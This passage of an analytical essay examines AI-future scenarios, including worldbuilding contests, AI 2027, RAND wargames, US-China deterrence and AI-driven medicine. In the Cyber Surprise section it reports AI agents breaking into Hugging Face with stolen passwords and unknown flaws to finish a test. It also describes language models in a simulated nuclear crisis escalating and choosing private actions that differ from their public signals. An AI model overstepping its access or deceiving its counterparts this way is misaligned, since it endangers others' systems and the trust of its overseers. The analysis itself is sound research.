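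Kokotajlo suggested telling entrants to describe a realistic world first, then a series of actions that steer it towards a good outcome. The actions could be very hard, since a difficult goal is still something to aim for, but entrants couldn't assume good luck. He thought judges could mark down entries that broke this rule, and that it was even more important to warn anyone planning to use the winning worlds as a guide. The organiser agreed that success through people's efforts was more interesting than luck, and said the team would consider changing the rules.

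Kokotajlo's rule can be applied to the published worlds. *Core Central* would do poorly because it assumes that intent analysis, its way of reading AI systems' plans, would work. Yass did better, since people can build tools and confront world leaders, but he still relied on the luck of an AI system revealing its dangerous plans before it could hide them. Wagner later admitted that prediction markets spread too easily in his world. He considered this less serious because people could make it happen by working hard, which is a reasonable defense under Kokotajlo's rule.

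The rule is harder to apply than it looks. Wagner thought many of his fellow entrants didn't know that making AI safe was a difficult problem, so they made their scenarios too easy without realizing it. A warning against this might not have helped unless it also identified which facts were in dispute. Experts also disagree about which values are realistic, so two judges could mark the same entry very differently.

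It can also be unclear which facts are beyond anyone's control. In 2022, Kokotajlo gave the speed of takeoff as one such fact, but his team's Plan A is mainly meant to slow takeoff by treaty. Chinese leaders would decide whether China signs, which makes it a matter of luck for American leaders. The COVID comparison fits less well here because the virus was already infectious when governments began making decisions, while some facts about AGI depend on what people do beforehand.

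The remedy would work better if the author didn't choose the uncertain facts. *Intelligence Rising* already uses dice to decide whether a deployed AI system is safe, and Adler rolled dice to determine his character's values. Contest organizers could assign each entrant a takeoff speed and a level of difficulty for making AI safe, then check which strategies recur in the good endings. Authors with their own plan could write it out twice, once with favourable facts and once without.

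Easy mode is also less of a problem when authors are open about it. The defender in the 2022 discussion saw nothing unrealistic in someone who expects AGI to end in disaster with 70 percent probability writing about the other 30 percent. The defender saw a danger in futures with perhaps one chance in 100,000, because a well-told story would make them seem much more likely than they were. Each convenient assumption makes a future less likely. If a plan needs five independent facts to be favourable, and each has an even chance, the chance of getting all five is only about 3 percent.

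### Why detail persuades

Even a short story quickly becomes unlikely as steps are added. If it has ten independent steps, each 80 percent likely, the chance that all of them happen is only about 11 percent (0.8^10). Readers may well find every step believable and conclude that the whole story is believable too.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed how strong this mistake is in a 1983 paper on what they called the conjunction fallacy. They described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination, and asked students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85 percent chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The extra detail matched the description of Linda, and the students apparently judged how good the match was instead of how likely it was to be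 true.

Professionals made a similar mistake. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of analysts for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate was about 0.14 percent in the first group and 0.47 percent in the second. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the break, so they rated the two events together as more than three times as likely as the break alone, even though the combination was less likely. Almost every line of a good scenario makes later events seem more likely in the same way, because authors try to give each event a cause.

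Reading several scenarios to correct this can cause a different error. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studied political experts' forecasts for two decades, asked specialists to work through detailed possible futures for countries such as Canada, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). When the specialists split a broad outcome into versions and judged the probability of each separately, the total rose. Probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes could add up to well over 100 percent. The effect was strongest among open-minded experts, who normally made better forecasts, because they found it easy to imagine how each story could come true.

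People can give an event a higher total probability when they judge its possible causes separately, an effect called unpacking. An official might give AI a 10 percent chance of causing a national emergency by 2035. Asked separately about cyberattacks, engineered diseases, market crashes and runaway systems, the same official might give each a 6 percent chance. If no two of these could happen together, the total would be 24 percent. The higher estimate may be better, since the official may have overlooked some dangers at first, but anyone using both numbers should recognize that they conflict. Readers of a scenario set can guard against such conflicts by making their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures add up to no more than 100 percent.

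Multiplying the probabilities of a story's steps can also lead people to underestimate how likely its ending is. Events in a story are rarely independent, and if each of ten steps is 95 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 60 percent chance. Other stories may also reach the same ending. Twenty mutually exclusive stories with a 2 percent chance each would make their shared ending 40 percent likely. Showing that the details of *AI 2027* are improbable therefore does little to establish whether AI will take over.

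### Useful without being likely

Many defenders of scenarios accept these criticisms but say they never claimed their futures were likely. The Future of Life Institute required entrants to build believable, consistent worlds but didn't limit them to the most probable ones, because it wanted to learn which futures people would find desirable.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners choose scenarios that are plausible, highly consequential and hard to prepare for, especially those nobody has prepared for yet. They warn against concentrating on comfortable futures that merely seem probable, and say that tools built for a difficult case often work in easier ones. They also want forecasts to address what would change under different policies. An official who is told only that an event has a 20 percent chance doesn't know whether a particular action would change that to 10 percent or 30.

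This is a good defence of scenarios as a way to prepare, but likelihood still matters when preparations cost money or conflict with one another. Stronger cyber defences are worth having in most futures, but nationalising AI companies would be very expensive if the future that justified it never came. A government considering it would need to know how likely that future was.

The contest's defender also compared an unlikely scenario to the business plan of an ambitious start-up. A private company's plan to build an orbital rocket, win NASA contracts and use the profits to settle Mars would once have sounded like science fiction, but it gave the company's engineers something to work towards. The comparison fits Aguirre's idea of worldbuilding as setting a goal, but it leaves out the many start-ups whose equally vivid plans failed. The contest's worlds also need dozens of governments to cooperate,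 whereas a company can decide for itself which rocket to build.

### Testing a policy by writing its scenario

Scenario scrutiny, the AI Futures Project's test of writing a story in which a policy succeeds, can expose gaps in even a simple rule. Suppose companies must stop training an AI system as soon as it passes a test of dangerous abilities. The rule looks clear until somebody has to write the year in which it first applies:

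1. In March 2029, a system at the leading company passes the test. The author has to decide who ran the test and whether the company could have avoided running it.
2. The company says the result was a fluke and asks to repeat it. Somebody needs the power to refuse.
3. A competitor with a similar system says it hasn't finished testing and keeps going. The leader's investors want to know why their company alone should stop.
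4. After four months, the government has to decide what would allow training to start again, and finds that nobody wrote this into the rule.

The author can fix the policy at each point, perhaps by having an outside body test every company at the same time. The policy may end up much better, or the author may conclude that no version of it works.

One of the project's checks is whether everyone in the story acts in their own interests. A reader objected that this makes little sense with leaders such as Donald Trump, since a public insult from Xi Jinping could change American policy even if neither country's interests had changed. The project agreed that people don't always act in their own interests. It counts against a plan if the plan succeeds only because a major government acts against its interests, but the author can still argue that the government is likely to do so. The reply is reasonable,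 but the check still depends heavily on the author's idea of what a government's interests are.

Another reader pointed out that every detailed scenario contains hidden decisions about authority, such as who may order a pause, who can overrule that order and who will obey it without being forced. If no institution could legitimately give the order, more detail would only make an impossible story more convincing. Checking for these decisions is a useful addition to the test, and would have shown how little Plan A contains about settling disputes.

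People also disagree about whether critics should have to write rival scenarios, as Kokotajlo has asked them to. In an online discussion of that request, one participant said a critic can find a serious error without predicting almost everything about AI and society. Others thought more stories, especially very different ones, would still help. Another participant wanted forecasters to spend their time on a few basic assumptions, such as whether AI can rapidly improve itself, because these largely decide the conclusion before anyone writes a plot. Adding scenes to a scenario that already assumes an answer to that question doesn't test the answer.

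Scenario scrutiny is also open to both problems described above. A policy's supporters can write a story in which it faces few difficulties, and the details meant to expose the policy's weaknesses may instead make the story more persuasive, just as the invasion of Poland persuaded the analysts. The test is therefore much more useful when an opponent of the policy writes the other half of the story and tries to make the policy fail by means a real government or company would use.

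## How scenarios treat war and nuclear weapons

The United States and China lead the race to AGI in most published scenarios, and both have nuclear weapons. Some authors make peace a condition of the exercise, some write stories that show how governments avoid war, and some give participants a crisis to respond to.

### Peace as a rule

The Future of Life Institute's contest ruled out major wars between 2022 and 2045. That is a fairly mild assumption if war between great powers is rare. If the chance of such a war is 1 percent each year, the chance of avoiding one for 23 years is about 79 percent (0.99^23). At 3 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one falls to about 50 percent.

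A rule that excludes war suits an exercise about goals, since nobody's goals for 2045 include a world war, but it is much less suitable for choosing how to reach them. Suppose one entrant imagines a United States that races ahead in AI and shares nothing, while another imagines one that gives up part of its lead in exchange for inspections. If war cannot happen, the first country grows faster and faces no consequences for frightening its rivals.

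The organisers partly dealt with this by asking every entrant, "How has your world avoided major AI/AGI arms races and wars?" Entrants therefore started from a fixed outcome and had to explain how it came about.

### How the contest's worlds kept the peace

The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why two governments might fight even when a deal would leave both better off. They may hide their strength and intentions from each other, or one may doubt that the other will keep its promises once it grows stronger. AGI could make both problems worse. The contest's worlds were better at solving the first.

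In Yass's winning world, an AI system predicts human extinction and frightened governments form an alliance. A government that believes a rival's laboratory might end the world has a reason to join an alliance, but also a reason to bomb the laboratory. Governments would probably distrust a prediction from a competitor that wanted them to stop developing AI. The scenario would be more convincing if several countries could check the prediction by repeating the test on their own AI systems.

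Countries in *Core Central* join a worldwide AI network because its members become richer. That could be reason enough for small countries with few alternatives. But a nuclear-armed government that stayed out would see its neighbours grow stronger every year, and might confront them while it still could. For the story to work, every nuclear-armed government must prefer giving up control to such a confrontation.

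In *Hall of Mirrors*, nobody races to build a second AGI because few people understand what the only one can do. This peace depends on that ignorance, which one well-informed spy could end. Armies would also still have plenty to compete over in ordinary AI.

Wagner's scenario relies on better government. Its countries use prediction markets and "liquid democracy", in which citizens can vote directly or lend their votes to somebody they trust. These countries become competent enough to agree on a plan for AI. Good forecasts could stop a leader from starting a war in the false belief that it would be short. But a competent government can also compete more effectively in an arms race, and a market that correctly predicts that an attack would succeed might encourage a leader to launch it.

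Wagner's reforms are the most useful of these ideas now, because governments could start on them before AGI exists. All four worlds give a weak account of the period when one country can see that another is about to win.

### The military side of AI 2027

Much of *AI 2027* covers that period. In the AI Futures Project's story, Chinese officials are already discussing a blockade or invasion of Taiwan in mid-2026, because the island makes the chips that America has and China lacks. Chinese spies think they can steal OpenBrain's AI, but perhaps only once, since the company would notice and tighten its security, so they have to choose between taking Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model.

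In AI 2027, Chinese spies wait until February 2027 to steal Agent-2. They use an insider's password to get into about 25 servers and copy roughly 4 percent of the model from each, all in less than two hours. The American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in return, but these do little damage because China has moved 40 percent of its AI computing power to a site with no outside connections. Both countries then move forces around Taiwan.

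By August, American officials are asking whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and whether a six-month lead would be enough to leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". They prepare several plans:

- The government could take data centres from OpenBrain's American competitors and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 percent.
- The Pentagon could attack Chinese data centres with conventional weapons.
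- Diplomats could negotiate an arms control treaty, though officials prefer to increase America's lead.

In the scenario, China has 10 percent of the world's AI computing power and is two months behind the United States. It wants a treaty because it is losing, but the Americans are ahead and so ignore its approaches. Chinese hawks again recommend action against Taiwan, whose factories make more than 80 percent of American AI chips.

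Each government acts in its own interest throughout, which makes this thread more convincing than most of the contest's explanations. But the story needs a reason for China not to attack once it expects to lose permanently. China might fear nuclear retaliation, or a blockade of Taiwan might work too slowly. A blockade would stop new chips from reaching America but leave existing data centres running, and in the story superintelligence arrives only four months after August. A blockade would be much more effective against a takeoff that lasted several years.

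The treaty in both endings appears to solve Fearon's second problem, because the two countries' AI systems help enforce it. Each government has to trust these systems instead of the other government's promises, and in the race ending that trust is fatal.

### Deterrence in AI 2040

In *AI 2040*, the two countries agree to a deal called Plan A before either is close to winning the AI race. If inspections fail, the deal relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", named after the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed. Applied to AI, this implies that a country that broke the deal and began to race would lose the data centres it was using to do so.

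Threatening to destroy computers has an advantage over threatening cities, because carrying out the threat need not kill many people. But a country can't destroy chips it hasn't found, so the threat does little to deter a secret project. Bombing the territory of a nuclear power is also so dangerous that the cheating government might not expect anyone to do it.

Plan A also conflicts with the usual advice about protecting AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller sorts the ways to prevent attacks on AI projects into three kinds. A country can make its facilities hard to damage, threaten to retaliate, or offer rivals something that makes peace more attractive, such as shared technology. Plan A uses threats and offers, but it requires each country's data centres to remain vulnerable. Even if a government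 could describe burying its computers under a mountain as a sensible precaution, its partner would see it as preparing to cheat.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. The United States could begin this without China's consent. The strategy would do less than Plan A to reduce the risk of someone losing control of an AI system, because companies would continue research at whatever speed they chose.

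Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that inspections would work for AI. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, they argue that arms control suits nuclear technology because the technology needs visible facilities and has few other uses. The same AI system may run a warehouse or plan an air raid, so inspectors would have to examine a country's military and commercial secrets to tell the difference. They suggest a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would use separate hardware or verifiable watermarks to distinguish military AI from civilian AI. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of valuable markets.

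Plan A tries to avoid this problem by publishing research and monitoring computing power, so inspectors don't have to work out the purpose of each system. The plan would still expose a great deal, and the cartel would do little about a civilian system that was dangerous in itself.

By 2040 in the story, AI systems can also block an unprovoked nuclear attack. Such a system would have to distinguish an unprovoked attack from retaliation, possibly within minutes. A system that might block retaliation by mistake would weaken the deterrence it was meant to protect. Each government would also need to be sure that its rival's missiles were controlled in the same way.

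### Two Moonshots

RAND's exercises begin with a crisis already under way. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called *Two Moonshots*. As in RAND's other exercises, participants advised the American president, and nobody played China.

In the first turn, according to intelligence reports, the Chinese Communist Party has approved a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says its AI has passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI, and asks for direct government support.

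Participants had no good way to check either claim. The Chinese deadline might have been unrealistic, and the American company stood to gain from being believed. A test score might not have settled the matter. Attendees at a discussion organised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought that benchmark-based definitions of AI were a poor guide to strategic risk. They wanted to know whether a system could automate much of research and development, work on its own for long periods or affect the outcome of a war.

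Many participants in *Two Moonshots* wanted to help American companies with investment, looser energy rules and access to private or even classified data. They disagreed much more about China, for two main reasons:

- Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage took aggressive options more seriously, including some that could make a crisis with China less stable. They also wanted to bypass the government's normal procedures to save time.
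- Those who worried most about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Participants who were less worried about this wanted to speed up American work or hold China back.

Governments could therefore study, before a crisis, how long the advantage of being first would last, a question the exercise identifies but cannot answer. Participants wanted the government to be able to work this out quickly, but even the best intelligence about a Chinese laboratory would not show how useful a new technology would be ten years later.

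### Cyber Surprise

RAND published its results from *Cyber Surprise* in March 2026. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions held in 2025 with RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior national security officials.

The story begins when American intelligence discovers LING MAO, a Chinese AI system that can analyse, write and repair software. American spies are losing the access they have had to Chinese networks for years because the system is fixing the weaknesses they used. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American factories, banks and telephone companies. Others cripple services in Taiwan just before a typhoon that threatens its chip production. The evidence points to Beijing, but the attacker could be an AI system that its operators no longer control, or somebody taking advantage of the confusion.

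Many participants wanted to sabotage the Chinese system, LING MAO, or use America's remaining access before it disappeared, and some suggested stealing the system. Several called the choice "use it or lose it" because they feared a permanent change in the balance of power and thought that justified the risk of retaliation. They knew little about what LING MAO could do, or even how far comparable American systems had progressed.

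In this story, China first repairs its own computers. The repairs were defensive, but they frightened the other side because they closed off a way to attack. Participants were considering sabotage before they knew who was responsible for the attacks that followed. Real officials might react similarly if a rival suddenly became much harder to spy on.

One part of the story became easier to believe in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. CSIS's *Red Kraken* explains that they used stolen passwords and previously unknown software flaws to complete a test they had been given. A government that found a similar intrusion in a power station during a crisis might easily assume that a foreign state had ordered it.

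The scale of the attacks is more doubtful. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) points out that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of what strategists expected. He thinks AI will probably weaken the limits that have kept these operations small, though some limits more than others. *Cyber Surprise* assumes that AI has already weakened them.

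*Infinite Potential*, RAND's report on its seven *Societal Warfare* games, describes a Chinese campaign that exploits Americans' anger about lost jobs and unsafe AI, then escalates to physical attacks on American AI infrastructure. Players struggled to distinguish protest, foreign influence and sabotage quickly enough to respond. An attack on a data centre might therefore begin long before anyone recognised it as an act of war.

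### Fear of a lasting advantage

AGI could cause a nuclear crisis without controlling any missiles, because a government might take military risks if it believed that whoever developed AGI second would never catch up. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Jim Mitre of RAND asked American officials to imagine an AI company announcing a model that could do the work of a million elite programmers "at the touch of a button". A rival government would have to decide within weeks what this meant for its own security.

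RAND's *The Race to AGI* (2025) compares the competition to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. In this illustration, the first number is how well the United States does and the second is how well China does:

| | China is careful | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **The United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

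The United States does better by racing whether China is careful (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). The same is true for China, so both race and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both were careful.

The result depends on how much each government expects to gain by winning the race. Suppose both believe that even the winner would probably lose control of its AI, so that racing against a careful rival is worth only 2. Each would then prefer to be careful as long as the other was (3 against 2). They would no longer need to be forced to cooperate, but each would need proof that the other was being careful. This matches the split in *Two Moonshots*, where the participants who worried most about safety were also the most interested in an agreement.

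*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models competition between the United States and China as a series of decisions, so each country can respond to the other. Panellists at a Federation of American Scientists discussion warned against treating the competition as a simple or symmetrical race. For example, China might care more about using AI in factories than about reaching AGI first, in which case American leaders could create the race they feared.

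A lead in AGI may also be hard to use. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) says an American government project would need a plan for exploiting its lead without using violence, taking away other countries' sovereignty or provoking retaliation. She thinks this may be impossible, in which case the project should put diplomacy first.

### Preventive attack

A country that expects to fall permanently behind might attack its rival's AI programme while it still can. Suppose its leaders rate the harm of a rival's lasting advantage at 100. They think the rival has a 40 percent chance of gaining that advantage, and that bombing its data centres would cut the chance to 20 percent. The attack is then worth 20 to them (0.2 × 100), before they subtract any harm it might cause, including the risk of a nuclear war, which they rate at 2,000.

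If leaders see a 5 percent chance that attacking the data centres would lead to nuclear war, the expected loss is 100 and they should not attack. At 0.5 percent, the expected loss is 10 and attacking looks sensible. In a crisis, leaders would have to guess these numbers, and small changes in very uncertain guesses could reverse the decision.

One objection is that an attack may delay the victim only briefly. The victim may have copies of its AI elsewhere, its researchers would still know how to build another, and it would have a strong reason to hurry. Governments have also decided against similar attacks before. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 but held back, even though China couldn't yet retaliate with nuclear weapons.

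That precedent is less reassuring for attacks that nobody can trace. Mueller observes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a large bombing raid would be obvious, but a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination might not be. Threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker who expects to remain unknown. Leaders might therefore start with something small and deniable, and escalate if it failed. RAND has built a game, Breakwater, to study when rivals would try such attacks and how their beliefs about AI's progress affect the decision. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) presents only observations from early plays.

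### Threats to second-strike forces

Second-strike forces are the nuclear weapons that would survive an enemy's attack and could be used to retaliate, such as missiles on hidden submarines. They are the main reason a nuclear power can't expect to attack another without being punished for it. In some scenarios, AGI ends this protection by finding the submarines, disabling the missiles or shooting them down.

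Fearon, writing for Kreps and colleagues, thinks AI is very unlikely to let a country destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons. Suppose the enemy has 100 well-separated weapons and AI gives the attacker a 97 percent chance of destroying each one. On average three would survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 is only about 5 percent (0.97^100). To have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each one. The attacker could never test the whole plan in advance, and the defender could add decoys, move weapons at random or disconnect them from outside networks.

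The calculation assumes that each weapon survives or fails independently, but one secret flaw in the system that sends launch orders might disable many at once. The forum post *AI and the Probability of Conflict* argues that AGI differs from nuclear weapons because a country could use it precisely and without being noticed. For example, an AI system might sit undetected in a radar network. The possibility of such a hidden attack is the best reason to doubt Fearon's conclusion, although the attacker would still have to risk its own cities by relying on a flaw it had never been able to test.

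Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders think AI can do. A government that wrongly expected AI to make its missiles useless next year might put them on higher alert, hand launch authority to local commanders or attack first. Scenario writers who treat a disarming strike as easy may strengthen that belief.

Fearon is more worried about AGI helping individuals and small groups obtain weapons of mass destruction, because threatening to retaliate against a government does not deter them.

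### Faster decisions

AI could also leave leaders less time to think. If one country's military uses AI to detect and respond to threats within seconds, its rival may feel it must do the same. A false alarm could then start a chain of responses before anyone checks it. In *AI 2027*, the president asks whether it is safe to connect AI to the networks that control military forces, and OpenBrain reassures him with tests that later prove inadequate.

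A country whose submarines would survive an attack can wait for better information, and it can keep people in charge of nuclear launches even if AI runs much of the rest of its military. The danger of rushed or automated launch decisions is greatest for countries that doubt their weapons would survive, so threats to second-strike forces and pressure to act quickly make each other worse.

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether faster AI development is more dangerous. Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell what their rivals have and may miscalculate. She thinks a faster, more open race would shorten this period, and that AGI might later help governments predict one another's behaviour. Brundage in effect argues that speed is the problem, because competitors neglect safety and security to stay ahead.

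Kreps's argument depends on openness as much as speed, but fast development may not be open. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain moves very fast and keeps its best systems secret to protect its lead. Both governments therefore face the uncertainty that worries Kreps as well as the haste that worries Brundage.

### Frontier models in simulated nuclear crises

Human players can take part in only so many of these crises, so researchers have started to use language models as players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. One country had better technology and the other a stronger conventional army. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

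The games used seven kinds of crisis, including a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and a threat to a government's survival. Each turn had three stages:

1. Each model assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's likely intentions.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action and stated how confident it was.
3. It chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match.

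Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from total surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw a description of each option but no numbers showing which was more severe. Occasionally an "accident" replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told. Each model remembered recent moves better than old ones, except for major betrayals.

Payne reports that the usual reluctance to use nuclear weapons didn't stop the models from escalating to them. Full strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. Threats produced counter-escalation more often than compliance, and conflicts escalated faster when both sides' threats were believable. No model ever gave in or withdrew, even when losing badly, though some reduced the level of violence.

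Deadlines changed the results considerably:

| Model | Games won, all conditions | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 of 12 | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 12 | 0% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4 of 12 | – | – |

GPT-5.2 was fairly passive in open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it would otherwise lose by a fixed deadline. This resembles the reasoning behind a preventive attack. The evidence is thin, though, because the published percentages imply that GPT-5.2 played only four open-ended games against other models.

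Models cannot simply stand in for leaders, because a president who orders a nuclear attack may die, along with everyone he knows, while a model can only lose a game. Payne argued in earlier work that machines lack the bodies and emotions that shape human judgement about war. Leaders also have advisers who can object and officers who may refuse an order, but each country in the simulation had a single decision-maker.

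The game itself may have encouraged escalation. Every match had a winner, and 86 percent ended in a knockout, so a model that backed down was likely to lose. Real leaders can sometimes retreat and call it a success, as both sides did after the Cuban missile crisis. The models' training data probably also included a lot of writing about nuclear strategy. When their behaviour resembles a famous theory of escalation, it may be copied from that writing and so not be independent evidence for the theory.

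No humans played the same games, so the tournament can't show how much of the aggression was peculiar to AI. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the situation. Payne says that simulations like his are useful only if researchers check them against what is known about human reasoning.

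The results are more directly relevant to AI as an adviser. Defence ministries are already exploring its use in crisis decisions, and an official who asks a model for options should know that changing the deadline may change the advice. The results also suggest a risk for the AI Futures Project's proposed online wargame. If language models play leaders who never back down, players may conclude that real leaders wouldn't either.

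## How scenarios treat disease

In hopeful scenarios about AGI, AI cures most illnesses and people live much longer, while in others it makes a new virus or helps someone make one. These possibilities are hard to separate because an AI system that understands biology well enough to design a medicine may also understand it well enough to help design a weapon. Yet most scenario exercises deal with only one of them. The Future of Life Institute's contest, which ruled out global catastrophes, asked about cures, while RAND wrote a scenario about an outbreak.

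### Longer lives in the contest's worlds

The Future of Life Institute asked entrants to give separate life expectancy figures for the richest and poorest people, and to explain why those figures had changed since 2022. Entrants therefore had to decide both whether new medicine would be invented and who would get it.

Yass's winning world relies on Brightmoss, a single cure for most diseases, but he told the Future of Life Institute that real life extension would probably take more than one medicine. He thought a single treatment that did so much would almost have to be alive, and that this would frighten people, so he chose a name that might make it less scary. In the Cambridge team's world, according to CSER, the AI network picks up local ideas for improving healthcare. That world also has anti-ageing drugs, but the team's Future of Life Institute interview is mostly about government. The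 Future of Life Institute describes *Hall of Mirrors* as combining better medicine with lasting inequality, so it is the world where the prompt's two figures are most likely to differ.

The entrant dw2, who isn't among the winners described here, gave a bolder answer. In dw2's world, people in every country and income group expect to live "at least another hundred years", because cheap treatments repair the damage that builds up with age or replace whole organs. For people to average another hundred years, their risk of death would have to stay at about 1 percent a year, roughly what someone in their early sixties faces in a rich country today. Nobody in 2045 could have lived the extra century yet, so their expectation would rest on a forecast.

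Such treatments would be hard to test in people. The same entrant's *A year by year timeline to 2045* (dw2, 2022) has researchers confirm in 2029 that a treatment extends the remaining lives of middle-aged dogs by 25 percent. If those dogs would normally live another six years, the gain is a year and a half, and a trial could detect it within several years. A 50-year-old person has about 30 years left, so the same trial in people would outlast the contest's entire timeline unless researchers found an earlier sign that ageing had slowed. AI might help find one, but researchers would still have to check it against actual deaths.

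### Can medicine advance ten times faster?

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expects "powerful AI" to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He uses the term for AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies. One reason he gives for this prediction is that a tiny number of scientists make many of the most important discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck.

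Amodei doubts that a century of progress could happen in one year. Shimabukuro (2026), in a commentary written with ChatGPT, points out that Amodei's essay allows for animal experiments and clinical trials, which are necessary however clever the reasoning.

Even Amodei's pace might be too slow for the contest's worlds. If AGI arrived in 2040, the latest date the rules allowed, that pace would give medicine about 50 years of progress by 2045. The 50 years before the contest brought much better cancer treatment and drugs that control HIV, but most diseases remained far from a cure. Brightmoss would need an earlier AGI, a faster pace or unusually good luck.

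Amodei also suggests that life expectancy could reach 150. AI for Less Suffering, a website that collects claims about AI, quotes his reasoning that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so another doubling would be "on trend". This is a weak argument, because much of the earlier rise came from saving children. If half of a population dies at birth and the other half at 80, life expectancy is 40. Saving all the babies would double it to 80 without slowing anyone's aging. A second doubling would require most people to live longer than anyone ever has.

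Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei's essay, calls his vision inspiring but has reservations. A common objection is that clinical trials give slow feedback, which better thinking cannot speed up. One commenter at Asimov Press thought this mattered little if a century of science was happening in a decade, and pointed out that the mathematician John von Neumann never discovered a drug but helped develop the digital computer, which has contributed to many medical advances. This is a good example of one person's work speeding up a whole field, but computers took decades to have that effect on medicine.

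To illustrate the objection, suppose a new medicine takes four years of laboratory work, seven years of trials and one year of regulatory review. If AI makes the laboratory work ten times faster and changes nothing else, the total falls from 12 years to 8.4, a reduction of 30 percent. Making the whole process ten times faster would require a reduction of 90 percent.

AI could increase the number of new medicines without making any one of them arrive much sooner. About nine in ten medicines that enter human trials fail. If AI chose candidates so well that only half failed, the same number of trials would produce five times as many successes.

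Trials could also become shorter. Amodei argues that many take so long because the drugs barely work, so researchers need a lot of evidence to detect any effect. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a trial of a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Regulators can move quickly too. British and American authorities approved COVID-19 vaccines for emergency use about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. Those vaccines worked well, and so many people were catching the virus that the trial results came within months.

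Amodei's prediction is therefore most plausible for infections and other diseases where a treatment's effect can be seen quickly. It is much less plausible for ageing, which would have to be slowed for people to reach the longest lifespans imagined in the contest.

### Viral Uplift

A virus spreads without approval, so it doesn't face the delays that hold back a new medicine. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten RAND exercises about an AI-assisted pandemic. The 119 participants were senior government officials, analysts and specialists. As in RAND's other exercises, they had to recommend what the American government should do.

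In the story, somebody accidentally releases an AI-generated virus that causes a global pandemic. Several governments and non-state groups are also racing to acquire similar weapons. Participants had to respond to the outbreak while trying to prevent another.

Their advice depended on how they answered four questions:

- Does AI simply make existing biological threats worse, or does it change who can pose one and how?
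- Should the government restrict AI models, or concentrate on the people most likely to misuse them?
- At what point should the United States escalate, and what would deter its opponents?
- How much scientific and commercial progress should it give up for security?

The danger depends heavily on whether AI helps groups that can already make a dangerous virus or gives that ability to new groups. Suppose 20 groups in the world can make such a virus, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of releasing one, deliberately or by accident. The chance of at least one release that year is about 18 percent (1 − 0.99^20). If AI doubles the risk from each group, the chance rises to about 33 percent. If AI gives the same ability to 180 more groups, it rises to about 87 percent. A government could watch the original 20 groups, but it might not know who the new ones are.

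Deterrence is difficult in this story because the release was an accident. A threat of retaliation can persuade a government not to use a weapon, but it can't prevent a laboratory leak. It might make a government more careful, or encourage it to hide a leak during the days when a warning would be most useful.

The fourth question connects the two roles of disease. A rule that stops an AI model from answering questions about viruses would also hinder vaccine developers. Governments could let approved researchers use the full model, but then they would have to decide whom to approve, including in other countries.

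### Preparing for outbreaks or containing the technology

Participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. If cases double every four days, a government that notices an outbreak 12 days sooner faces an eighth as many cases when it begins to respond. Participants also wanted better ways to track who was acquiring such weapons, along with stronger intelligence and counterintelligence.

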